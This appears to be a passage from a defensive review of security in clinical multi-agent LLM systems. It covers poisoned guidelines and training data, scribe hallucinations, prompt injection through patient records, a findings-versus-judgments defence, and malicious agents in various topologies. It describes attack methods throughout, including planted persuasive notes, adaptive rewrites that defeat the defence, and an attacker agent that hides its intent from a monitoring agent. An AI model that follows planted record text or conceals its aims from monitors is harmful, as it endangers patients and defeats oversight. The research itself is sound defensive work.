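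There is little reason to rely on such an instruction, though, because ordinary software can compare two numbers without error. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review that discusses the result, calls for fixed checks of patient identifiers before the data reach the agent. Developers can also limit the tools. In a benchmark from Scale AI, agents can open only one patient's chart, through clinician-verified tools. Neither measure catches a letter about someone else that a clerk has scanned into this patient's chart, so the outside letters in the map need a separate check of the name and date of birth on the page.

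In a group of agents, a wrong look-up does the most damage when it happens before they start work. If one program fetches the wrong patient's chart and passes it to all of them, every agent reasons correctly about the wrong patient, and their agreement doesn't reveal the error. A mismatch between their data can reveal it if each agent looks up the chart separately.

### Retrieved guidelines and stored memory

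Developers often connect agents to a guideline library to give them a more reliable source than the model's memory. This helps only if the agent can tell a sound document from a corrupted one. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 emergency and inpatient cases, each time asking the model to choose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful change. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

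The models chose the wrong excerpt most often when a drug warning had been removed (61.7% of cases), compared with 54.2% when a dose had been altered and 11.9% when version data marked the wrong excerpt as archived. In about two thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent. The counts for each type of change add up to 12,002 decisions, more than the study's total, so these rates are less certain than the overall one. Still, the error rate was much lower with visible version data than with missing warnings, which suggests that a guideline library should give the agent the version and date along with the text.

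The order of the two excerpts had a stronger effect than any difference between models. The models chose the first excerpt in 72.7% of decisions. They picked the genuine guideline 82.3% of the time when it came first and 36.7% when it came second. Whoever controls the ranking of search results can therefore strongly influence the answer, so the map should list the search software among the writers. The models' stated confidence was a poor warning of error, since it was 0.9 or higher in more than a third of the wrong choices.

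The models saw the genuine guideline next to the corrupted one, which probably made the task easier, since a real agent seldom has both. On the other hand, they had to answer in one step and could not look anything up, which may have made it harder. The three models built to reason before answering were right in 71.2% of cases on average, compared with 57.4% for the rest.

Stored memory has received much less testing. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave an agent working in a simulated patient record a memory of its earlier failures so that it could avoid repeating them. Such a memory can also preserve a wrong lesson. If an agent stores the note "low oxygen after surgery was pneumonia" after one case, it may later apply that note to a different patient, the man with the new hip. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinical memory is contaminated, so the case for treating it as a risk rests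 on how it works. Agents write the entries themselves, nobody signs them, and a single bad entry can affect many patients. A builder can reduce the problem by storing the source case and an expiry date with each entry, or by not keeping memory across patients.

### Notes written by a language model

AI scribes make few mistakes per sentence, but a note has many sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, in which 1.47% contained a hallucination. If hallucinations occur independently, a 50-sentence note has about an even chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853⁵⁰ = 0.52). The evaluators judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

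An AI scribe can pass on errors that someone else made. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe included 11 of them in its notes and the other included 12. Of the ten mistakes that misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. Scribes can also record identity and allergies incorrectly. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera was wrong on only 2% of 2,160 data points, but the errors included nine dates of birth and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy.

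A clinician who reads the draft can correct such errors. Those that remain become part of the record, where other programs copy, summarise and reread them. For this reason, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that evaluations should follow errors beyond the signed note.

AI-written notes are a special hazard because a later agent may count one as new evidence when it only repeats an older note. Suppose the group's recommendation for the man with the new hip goes into his record as a consultation note. The record now contains two statements that CT has excluded an embolism, and the second rests entirely on the first. Suppose an agent starts from a 30% chance of embolism, and a valid negative scan would divide the odds by ten. The agent would lower its estimate to about 4% if it counted one negative report, and to about 0.4% if it counted both as independent. The correct figure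 is still 30%, because nobody has scanned him during this admission.

Liu and colleagues measured one pass through this loop. They had one model add a diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility. The diagnosis appeared nowhere else in the record. A second model then summarised the hospital stay. The main summarising model they tested included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of records when the condition often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it does not. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the difference.

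The second model almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. One turn therefore spread the error without making it more certain, but the error could still affect care. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

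AI-written summaries also did some harm when no error had been planted. When summaries filled half of the record, an AI grader rated the next model's output 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale than when copied snippets of the same length filled that half. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as modest, about half the normal variation between two runs. Copied notes that a model had only reworded caused no such loss, so the loss seems to come from the summaries' content rather than from AI phrasing.

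The rest of the argument is inference. The records in the experiment predate language models, the AI text was synthetic, and no clinician edited it between the two steps. Liu and colleagues did not run several turns in succession, test groups, or measure whether a model gives more weight to a claim that appears twice. The earlier arithmetic assumes that it does. Whether or not that is true, a builder can mark AI-written notes in the record and list the notes they draw on, so that a later agent can see that two statements have one source.

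### Sources missing from the map

An input map covers only the connections the hospital knows about. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey in which 72% of 250 health security and AI officials said AI tools or agents were in use without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, commissioned the survey. The 72% is a share of respondents, so it does not measure how many agents there are or show whether any of them can write to a patient's record.

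Such an agent can be connected through something as simple as a calendar invitation. In 2024, a transcription agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. In this case information leaked out of the hospital, but if a clinician pasted a summary like that into a chart, it would become an input for every agent that reads the notes. The builder can look for unknown writers by comparing the map with the record system's log of which accounts and programs have made entries.

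Poisoned training data cannot appear in the map, because the false information is already inside the model. NYU Langone describes a simulated attack in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. A larger training set does not necessarily make poisoning harder. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents for every model trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

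Training data can also deteriorate without an attacker. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated clinical text lost knowledge of uncommon findings. A hospital can rarely inspect a vendor's training data, but it can record which model and version each agent runs on. If all three specialists run on the same model, they share its flaws, even when the patient's record is accurate.

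## Protecting the record that every agent reads

A hospital can close some of the ways false statements get into a patient's record, but clinicians will keep pasting old notes and outside letters will keep arriving. A group of agents therefore also needs protection against false text already in the record. Most research on this problem concerns prompt injection, but a defence against planted text can also catch some honest mistakes, because a mistaken opinion in a note looks much like a planted one.

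### How readily single models follow planted text

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations in which a patient asked a commercial model for advice. In half of them, the researchers added hidden text to the patient's message. The text either used the patient's details to steer the model toward an unsuitable remedy or cited invented guidelines and meta-analyses. Three small models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without hidden text. Two turns later, 69.4% of the attacked conversations still contained the unsafe advice.

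Larger models did no better in a brief follow-up. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 runs. Newer models have replaced all six, and the attack altered the patient's message instead of the record, so these rates are a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital today.

The benchmark *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating a contaminated record. It has 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, each with misleading sentences that support particular wrong options. On average, eleven model configurations answered 71.1% of the original questions correctly, but 38.0% when one misleading sentence was added.

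When the sentence imitated a guideline, protocol or discharge note, 69.5% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 65.2% when it had no stated source and 18.5% when the patient made the claim. Invented exceptions to a clinical rule did about three times as much damage as irrelevant distractions. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. It made GPT-5.4 slightly harder to mislead but raised the failure rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

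A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the answers and judged that 38.2% were wrong, had been influenced by the false sentence and could cause serious harm. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% overall.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) uses a judge model to rate free-text answers for clinical harm from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counts as harmful, and 3 or more as severe. Of the 9,697 items, 644 place the attack in the user's question and 582 in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. The rest are harmless or borderline questions.

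Attacks in the question caused severe harm far more often than attacks in a document. Qwen-2.5-72B gave severely harmful answers in 65.7% of cases when the attack was in the question and 7.8% when it was in a document, although 53.1% of its answers in the document setting were at least moderately harmful. The true rates are probably lower, because the judge returned unusable output for 27% of the attacked items and the researchers counted all of these as unsafe. Every document test includes the poisoned document, so MPIB does not measure how often a search would retrieve it.

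### What happens when a whole group reads it

These studies attacked single models. Sakib and colleagues' October 2026 study asked whether a group does better, since its agents can check one another. They tested MDAgents, MedAgents and a single model, running on Qwen3.8-27B or Llama-3.3-70B. Their main test used 591 MedQA questions. For each question, they picked a random wrong option as the target and added one passage arguing for it at the end of the record.

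They repeated this with eight kinds of passage. Two gave the model orders, such as to disregard its instructions or adopt a persona. The other six used persuasion, such as an invented study, a reported consensus of a specialist team or an imitation of an alert from decision-support software. The attack success rate covers only cases the system answered correctly without an attack, and is the share of those in which the answer changed to the target. The table's averages for orders and persuasion are calculated from the study's results for each attack.

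| System | All eight attacks | Two that give orders | Six that persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 41.8% | 24.4% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 33.1% | 18.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 98.9% | 36.7% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 98.5% | 48.4% |

With Qwen, MDAgents appeared slightly safer than the single model, but only because it was better at resisting passages that give orders. It was no better at resisting persuasion. With Llama, orders almost always succeeded against both systems, and persuasion succeeded more often against MDAgents than against the single model. MedAgents was the only design that resisted persuasion better than a single model, but about one attack in five still succeeded against it.

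Every agent reads the same planted text, which pushes them all toward the same wrong answer, so a majority vote magnifies the error. When the attack led most of a Llama team to agree on a wrong answer, that answer was almost always the attacker's target.

For example, a planted note made MDAgents recommend reassurance instead of zidovudine for the newborn exposed to HIV. Writing the note required no knowledge of the baby's test results, so the attacker could have written it for any patient. Each agent read it as the opinion of colleagues who had already reviewed the case. An agent that had never seen the note could have asked why an exposed newborn was getting no treatment, but every agent in the group had seen it.

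Agents may not be able to tell from one another's messages that an answer came from a doubtful note. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) gave three models MedMisBench questions with either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion that a certain option was correct. The models adopted the wrong option 10 to 27 percentage points more often after the bare assertion, yet 73–93% of their visible answers to those questions did not mention the assertion.

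A monitoring model caught 78% of the corrupted decisions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, when it was given an open model's full reasoning and a description of what to look for. It caught at most 32% when it could see only the visible answers. Agents in a group normally see only one another's visible output, so checking the record is more promising than watching the discussion for signs of influence.

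### Why existing defences miss clinical opinions

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions, in line with the usual definition of the attack. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, defines it as an input that a model interprets "as instructions rather than data". A planted specialist opinion can succeed even if the model treats it as data, because the model relies on it as if it were genuine.

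Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences with their own, which checks clinical judgments against the patient's findings. The table gives the attack success rate for MDAgents on MedQA.

| Defence | How it works | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning | Tells the model that the data may try to change its instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the data | 25.7% | 55.5% |
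| Delimiters | Marks where the data begin and end | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | A classifier flags injected text, and a flagged record gets no answer | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | A trained model flags injected text, and a flagged record gets no answer | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | A model finds injected text and removes it | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | A Llama model trained to ignore instructions in data | – | 54.7% |
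| Check against findings | Removes judgments that the patient's findings do not support | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The gap is clearest with PromptGuard 2, which stopped both attacks that give orders but left the success rates of all six persuasive attacks unchanged. PromptArmor did somewhat better on MedQA but flagged none of the misleading texts in MedMisBench or MPIB. The note reporting an expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the existing defence that worked best against it.

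Some of these defences also have drawbacks. On records without an attack, Meta-SecAlign lowered the accuracy of MDAgents from 81.4% to 61.9%. A detector that withholds the group's answer when it detects an attack lets an attacker block advice on a patient by planting an obvious command in the record.

Warning models about false medical claims as well as instructions helps a little more. When Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added medical context might be false, outdated or misleading, the share of correct answers that turned wrong fell by 10 to 14 percentage points but remained between 28.5% and 57.4%. Letting models search the web and verify sources had a larger effect on a small set of very hard questions, cutting failures from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 78.3% to 40.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite.

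Combining several defenses does not remove the problem either. *Research on Security Enhancement Methods* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that scores text for abnormal commands and checks answers against medical evidence. In a simulation reported in little detail, false evidence was still the most successful of four attacks, with a success rate of 11.3%.

### Asking the model about the planted text alone

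A model that follows a planted opinion often has the knowledge to reject it. Sakib and colleagues took the records in which a system had chosen the attacker's target and asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the planted text. In 84–89% of these records, the model answered that they did not. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in nine frontier models, where a good initial diagnosis did not guarantee that the model would keep it under pressure.

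In the separate question, the model evaluates a claim instead of answering a clinical question, and its evidence no longer includes the planted text. The model is also told to disregard who supposedly made the claim, so an appeal to expert consensus loses its force. The study did not measure how much the change of task or the instruction about sources contributed, but it tested whether removing the planted text matters.

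Asking a model to be critical of the record is not enough. In one comparison, Qwen read the whole record at once and listed the sentences that the findings did not support. On 50 very hard questions, it flagged true notes and parts of the case description. A system using this self-check had to answer 88% of the records again, compared with 40% for the full defence, and was less accurate when a true note was present.

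### Separating findings from judgments

The defence uses a distinction that clinicians already make in their notes. In the common SOAP format, the subjective and objective sections hold what the patient reported and what staff measured or observed, while the assessment and plan sections hold their conclusions. For example, a blood pressure of 152/94 is a finding, and "start treatment for hypertension" is a judgment. Evidence for or against the judgment can come from the findings but should not come from the judgment itself.

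The defence runs after the group has given its first answer:

1. **Separate.** A small model, Qwen3-4B, labels each sentence as a finding or a judgment. Symptoms, medical history, measurements, test results and completed treatments are findings. Diagnoses of the current problem, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims are judgments. A mixed or unclear sentence counts as a judgment, so wrapping a recommendation around a real test result does not protect it from checking.
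2. **Screen.** A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the judgments and the group's answer. It decides whether any judgment supports the answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. **Check.** In another call, the larger model compares each judgment with the findings and with its own medical knowledge. It does not see the group's answer.
4. **Remove.** The defence deletes the judgments that fail and leaves the rest of the record unchanged.
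5. **Decide again.** The group works through the shortened record, and its new answer is final. If every judgment passed, the first answer stands.

In the newborn's record, the statement that a detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk passes the check. The planted note fails because the findings do not support its reassurance. Without the note, MDAgents again recommends zidovudine. A builder can add this defence to an existing group without changing the agents' prompts or training.

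Each step can miss an injection. The following rates are averages over the systems and benchmarks, and count only records in which the system had followed the planted text. Separation labels the text as a judgment in 97% of records, screening sends 96% of these on to the check, and the check rejects the text in 87% of those it receives. Together, the three steps catch about 81% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.87). The check accounts for about 12 of the 19 percentage points missed, so a better checker would help more than a better labeler.

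### Results, cost and the contribution of each step

On MedQA, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 3.7–7.4% for every system. Accuracy on records without an attack changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The defence worked about as well on the MedMisBench questions, where the attack success rate for MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26–36% to 4–5%. It also protected groups running on MedGemma, a model with extra medical training. In a test of 100 cases, the attack success rate against MDAgents fell from 53.7% to 6.0%.

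It was less effective on MPIB, where harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. The attack may not have caused all the remaining harmful answers, because MPIB also counts any that the system would have given without the planted text. Severe harm fell by a larger proportion, from 10.0% to 2.1% with Llama. MPIB's own defences, a stricter system prompt and a filter for retrieved documents, changed the share of harmful answers by at most five percentage points and sometimes raised it.

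The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 MedQA records, plus the cost of running the group again when a judgment fails. Most of the $2 pays for labeling, which takes one model call per sentence, so a record a hundred times as long as an exam case would cost roughly 20 cents to check instead of a fifth of a cent. That is still a small price for protecting a clinical decision, but the extra calls could add a noticeable delay.

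Sakib and colleagues also removed one step at a time, using 100 MedQA cases and two of the attacks. To see whether the defence discards useful information, they added a true note to some records, worded like the planted text but supporting the correct answer. These are the results for MDAgents with Qwen:

| Version of the defence | Attack success | Accuracy with a true note | Records answered again |
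|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | 95% | 29% |
| Without separation | 26% | 98% | 15% |
| Without screening | 12% | 94% | 56% |
| Without the check, deleting every judgment in a screened record | 5% | 92% | 51% |

Separation provides most of the protection. Without it, the checker reads the planted text as part of the evidence and can use it to support the text's own claims. Screening mainly saves work by halving the number of records the group has to answer again.

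The version without the check is the most secure, since deleting every judgment also deletes the planted one. It lowers accuracy only slightly on these exam questions, because the findings usually contain everything needed for an answer. On much harder questions, it lowered a single model's accuracy from 52% to 40% when the note was true. A builder could reasonably choose this simpler, stricter version for a narrow task where the findings should be enough to determine the answer, such as checking a dose against weight and kidney function.

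### When the defence deletes something true

The checker keeps a judgment only if the model can confirm it, so the defence is least useful where the group most needs outside expertise. On MedQA, MDAgents with Qwen answered 89% of questions correctly without a note, 98% with a true note, and 93% with a true note and the defence. On the hardest MedMisBench questions, the corresponding figures were 37%, 83% and 52%, so the defence removed about two thirds of the true note's benefit. Of the cases where the defence removed a true note and the system then answered wrongly, 92% involved questions that the system also got wrong without the note.

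This loss is hard to avoid with text alone. Models tend to rely on notes, which makes true notes helpful but also makes planted ones dangerous, and the two can have the same form. For example, a specialist centre may write that a patient with a rare metabolic disease must avoid a common drug. If the model lacks information about the disease, the warning can look unsupported, and silently deleting it could hurt the patient. A builder can reduce this risk by showing the clinician any removed judgments beside the recommendation, with who wrote each one and when.

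Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources. They did not test this, but MedMisBench results with web search suggest that such access could help a strong model. The checker would then also rely on the guideline library, so an altered guideline could lead it to approve a planted note.

Real notes also contain many more judgments than exam questions, which usually leave the diagnosis for the candidate to work out. On records without planted text, the defence intervened in about 1% of cases and changed 0.2% of the correct answers. Both rates would probably be higher on a hospital record full of assessments and plans, so a hospital should measure them on its own records before letting the defence delete anything.

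### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows how the defence works can aim at a particular step in it. In tests with Qwen on 100 cases, the attacker presented a recommendation as a finding to mislead the labeler in one attack, and claimed in another that someone had already verified the recommendation against the findings. Each attack succeeded in at most 7% of cases. In the most effective of these attacks, the attacker argued against the other options without naming the target option, so that screening might overlook the message. This attack succeeded in 13–14% of cases with the defence and in about half without it.

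Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could retry. In this test, a second language model was given the system's final answer and rewrote the planted text up to five times, and the attack counted as successful if any version worked. These attacks succeeded in 27–35% of cases with the defence, compared with 54–84% without it. The attacking model had no information about the defence, so an attacker with both that information and repeated attempts might succeed more often.

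To repeat this attack in a hospital, someone would have to change a patient's record several times and see the group's answer after each change. An outsider who sends a single letter usually cannot do that, but a staff member or a compromised program with access to both the record and the output might. The hospital can make the attack harder by logging changes to the record between runs and holding back the group's output when someone repeatedly edits the same record and asks for a new answer.

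### False findings

The defence treats every finding as true, so it does not protect against an altered laboratory value. If an attacker changes a potassium result from a dangerous 6.8 to 4.1, the checker will reject a correct recommendation for urgent treatment because the findings no longer support it.

An accidental error can do the same, as in the case of the man with the new hip. The copied line about his negative CT angiogram is an imaging result, so under the labeling rules it counts as a finding and the defence never checks it. Worse, the defence uses the line as evidence when it checks everything else. If a doctor has written that an embolism is likely and the patient needs a scan today, the checker may judge that note unsupported and delete it.

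To protect test results in the record, a builder needs to compare them with the systems that produced them. Ordinary software can check whether the imaging department has a CT angiogram from the current admission and whether the potassium value in a note matches the laboratory's result. The builder can also have the agents take results directly from those systems and label any result that appears only in a note as unconfirmed. Symptoms and examination findings often exist only in the notes, so if one is doubtful, a clinician may need to ask the patient or repeat the examination.

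## Limiting the damage from a corrupted agent

Checks on the record cannot catch false information that starts inside one agent, such as a scan it invented or an argument it makes because its instructions were altered. The damage such an agent does depends largely on who reads its messages and what they can check for themselves.

### One hostile agent in four topologies

Chen and colleagues tested this with MedSentry, a set of 5,000 prompts that seek harmful medical advice on 25 topics, such as prescription drug abuse, delayed emergency care and false vaccine information. Three physicians guided the choice of topics. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, then reworded them to make the harmful intent less obvious.

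Groups of five GPT-4o agents discussed each prompt for one round. In the attack runs, the researchers replaced one agent with a malicious one told to put shortcuts and cost-cutting ahead of patient safety, invent studies, fabricate clinical data and claim that all specialists agreed with it. An AI evaluator scored the safety of the result from 0 to 90, with up to ten points for each of nine principles of medical ethics. The table shows this raw score and the fall in a second score that covers only the first 100 tokens of a response.

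| Topology | Raw score without attacker | Raw score with attacker | Fall in raw score | Fall in first 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 76.2 | 68.9 | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Layered | 77.8 | 74.3 | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 75.6 | 72.9 | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Decentralized | 82.8 | 80.6 | 2.7% | 2.6% |

The shared pool did worst and the decentralized group did best on both measures, but the order of the centralized and layered groups is uncertain. With the attacker present, the centralized group scored 73.5 on the prompts from GPT-4o and 70.1 on those from Claude. These scores average 71.8, but the printed average is 72.9. With the corrected average, the centralized group's raw score fell by 5.0%, more than the layered group's.

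The scores measure how ethically a group responds to harmful requests, so a fall of 9.6% does not mean that 9.6% more patients would receive bad advice. Without an attacker, topology made little difference to medical accuracy. All four groups scored between 74.8% and 77.2% on 100 MedQA questions. The shared pool scored slightly higher than the others, so a builder who compared only exam scores would have no reason to avoid it.

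### Who read the attacker's messages

In the shared pool, every agent read the attacker's claim directly. When an agent repeated the claim, all the others saw it again, so a single false statement could soon look like a common view.

In the layered group, the attacker's message passed through later layers, where other agents could correct or soften it. In the centralized group, the leader could leave the attacker's claim out, but any claim it accepted went straight into the final answer. The researchers never replaced the leader or an agent in the last layer with an attacker, so an honest agent always wrote the final summary in these two groups. Their scores therefore don't measure how either group performs when the agent writing the summary is corrupted.

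The decentralized result is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to redundancy and isolation, since agents can get information from several others without a common pool. But in their formal description, every pair of agents has a channel, so the attacker would be able to reach all four other agents, as it could through the shared pool. Separate conversations may make a false claim seem less like something the group already accepts, but the researchers did not test this.

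The paper's example, a question about venlafaxine and MDMA, is also less reassuring than the average. The attacker in the decentralized group proposed an 8-hour gap between the two drugs, and the group settled on 8 to 12 hours. All four groups answered in hours, although the researchers put the necessary gap at more than a week.

The groups are also hard to compare because the evaluator read the whole discussion in the shared pool and the decentralized group, but only the final verdict in the other two. The attacker's own messages could therefore lower a shared pool's score even if no other agent believed them. The scoring difference cannot explain why the decentralized group did well, but it may exaggerate the gap between the shared pool and the centralized group.

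The decentralized group also used the most tokens, about 36,600 per discussion compared with 19,000 for the centralized one. The argument for using the extra tokens rests on a difference of a few points on an AI evaluator's scale.

### More rounds and more agents

Longer discussions helped the attacker, especially in the centralized group. That group's raw score was 3.6% lower with an attacker than without one after one round, and 18.7% lower after three. Presumably the leader passed the false claim back to the specialists, whose next answers seemed to confirm it. The decentralized group still lost only 2–3%. In the layered group and the shared pool, the damage peaked in the second round and then eased slightly.

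Raw scores fell less in larger groups. The shared pool's score fell by 13.4% with three agents and 8.4% with six, while the centralized group's fell by 6.8% with three and 5.4% with six. But one attacker makes up a third of a three-agent group and only a sixth of a six-agent group, so the larger groups may simply have diluted the attacker's influence without being better at recognising false claims.

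Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, separated these two effects on questions about common sense, general knowledge and ethics. They gave a false passage to some of three agents, then compared the group's debate with a majority vote among three copies of the model that had the same information as the agents in the debate but never communicated. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the ethics questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it.

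When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate improved accuracy by up to 24 points over a vote without discussion. But when all three had read it, they were still far less accurate after debate than a single agent that hadn't. To find out whether discussion protects a clinical group, builders should also compare debate with a vote without discussion, because a group that stays accurate despite one bad agent may do so only because the good agents outvote it.

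### Screening agents with a questionnaire

Chen and colleagues added an enforcement agent to find and isolate the attacker. It first gives every agent a ten-item questionnaire based on psychological scales for traits such as manipulativeness and psychopathy. One item asks whether bypassing safety protocols may be necessary in an emergency. The enforcement agent actively monitors any agent that scores above 60 out of 100, and isolates it if its first message then contains unsafe or unethical content.

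Isolation works differently in each topology:

- In the shared pool, the agent loses its write access, and the system deletes what it has already posted.
- In the layered group, the system removes the agent and passes a safe placeholder to the next step.
- In the centralized group, the leader stops receiving the agent's messages, although the agent still receives the leader's.
- In the decentralized group, the other agents' connections discard its messages and the rest of the network keeps working.

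The paper reports recovery as an average of its two safety scores. It says this average rose from 69.1 to 76.0 in the shared pool, but also describes the rise as a 7.4% gain that leaves the group 2.4% below its score without an attacker. Both percentages imply a final score of about 74.2. The printed 76.0 equals the average without an attacker, so it may be a copying error. If the correct score is 74.2, the defence recovered about three quarters of the loss in the shared pool. It recovered around two thirds in the centralized and decentralized groups, and just over a third in the layered group.

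Stopping the attacker may not account for all of that improvement. Over three rounds, the attack lowered the decentralized group's score by 2–3% and the defence raised it by as much as 8.2%, which would put it above its score without an attacker. The enforcement agent may make the discussion more cautious in general, or the scores may vary widely from run to run.

A questionnaire is unlikely to catch an agent that hides its aims, because the agent can give harmless answers. In a three-round test, the researchers gave the attacker the enforcement agent's instructions, and the attacker hid its harmful intent at first. The defence then raised the centralized group's raw score by only 3.2 points (from 67.4 to 70.6), compared with 11.2 points (from 65.3 to 76.5) when the attacker did not have the instructions. Extra rounds of monitoring had added almost nothing in a separate test, but the attacker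 in that test did not know the rules.

The questionnaire could also flag honest agents. One item states that the most senior expert should make the final decision, which is how a centralized group works. The paper reports recovered safety scores but not how many attackers or honest agents scored above 60.

A more basic weakness is that accidental errors may go undetected. A radiology agent that invents a negative scan may have no harmful intent, and its message may look professional. Someone has to check the claimed scan against the imaging system to catch the error. MedSentry's behaviour check is closer to what a hospital needs than the questionnaire, but it would have to examine every agent's factual claims, including those of agents with low scores.

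### Four assistants recommending the wrong drug

An agent that makes the final decision has a harder time rejecting a lie when several advisers repeat it. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) gave an AI doctor four malicious assistants and 50 questions about common medicines. The assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. In one example, they persuaded the doctor to replace lisinopril, a standard blood pressure drug, with the antihistamine hydroxyzine.

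The researchers tried three versions of the doctor on Llama-3.3-70B. A scripted version had to accept any recommendation that more than three assistants shared, and gave a harmful answer to all 50 questions. A version told to respect the majority and a neutral version that was free to reason independently each gave harmful answers in 98% of cases. When a verifier agent checked each prescription against the guideline treatment and could override it, the rate of harmful answers fell to zero.

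The scripted result follows from the rule, because four assistants always exceed a threshold of three. The neutral doctor's 98% depends on how the study defined harm, so it may be less alarming than it looks. The study counted any difference from the reference answer in drug, dose or frequency as a successful attack, even if the doctor ignored the assistants. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral doctor often named the right drug with a different dose. Some differences in dose are dangerous, but many are within normal practice. Guidelines also offer several first-choice drugs for high blood pressure, and the study would count any of them except lisinopril as harmful.

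The paper reports no run without attackers, so it is unclear how often the doctor misses the exact reference answer when nobody is misleading it. A pilot on a single question gives some reason to expect a high rate. Two malicious assistants were enough to make the neutral doctor fail, while the version that followed the majority still passed. Dose differences unrelated to pressure from the assistants could explain this odd result. The paper also concludes that coordinated lies work better than scattered ones, but it reports no test in which the assistants recommended different wrong drugs.

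The verifier's perfect result is even less informative. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that its reference material included the study's correct answers, so it could restore them by comparing two prescriptions. A hospital verifier has no answer key, so it has to find the relevant guideline, decide whether it applies to the patient, and recognise exceptions. For example, the study's question about high blood pressure gave no patient details, and the correct answer was lisinopril. A verifier that always restored that answer would be dangerous for a pregnant patient, because lisinopril can harm a fetus. Fifty tests without a failure are also too few to rule out occasional failures.

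The experiment illustrates that a unanimous group can be wrong in a way that further discussion among its members will not fix. *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent groups (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes the classical limit for agreement among unreliable participants, which requires fewer than a third of them to be malicious. Four of the five agents in this experiment were malicious, and protection against a majority like that has to come from outside the group.

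### Hubs, chairs and last speakers

MedSentry never placed its attacker in the leader's role, but *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a false claim that started there. The study planted one claim, an outdated notice about a data source, in groups of agents built with common software frameworks and given non-clinical tasks. In both centralized frameworks tested, the claim reached every agent when it started with the central agent. When it started with an ordinary worker, it reached an average of 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

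These numbers support a centralized design only if the builder can protect the chair much better than the specialists. The central agent blocked most false claims that started elsewhere, but it spread its own to every other agent. In a broader test of six frameworks, a false claim was planted in the first agent's instructions. In five groups, every agent ended up relying on that claim, including some groups that had agents assigned to review the work.

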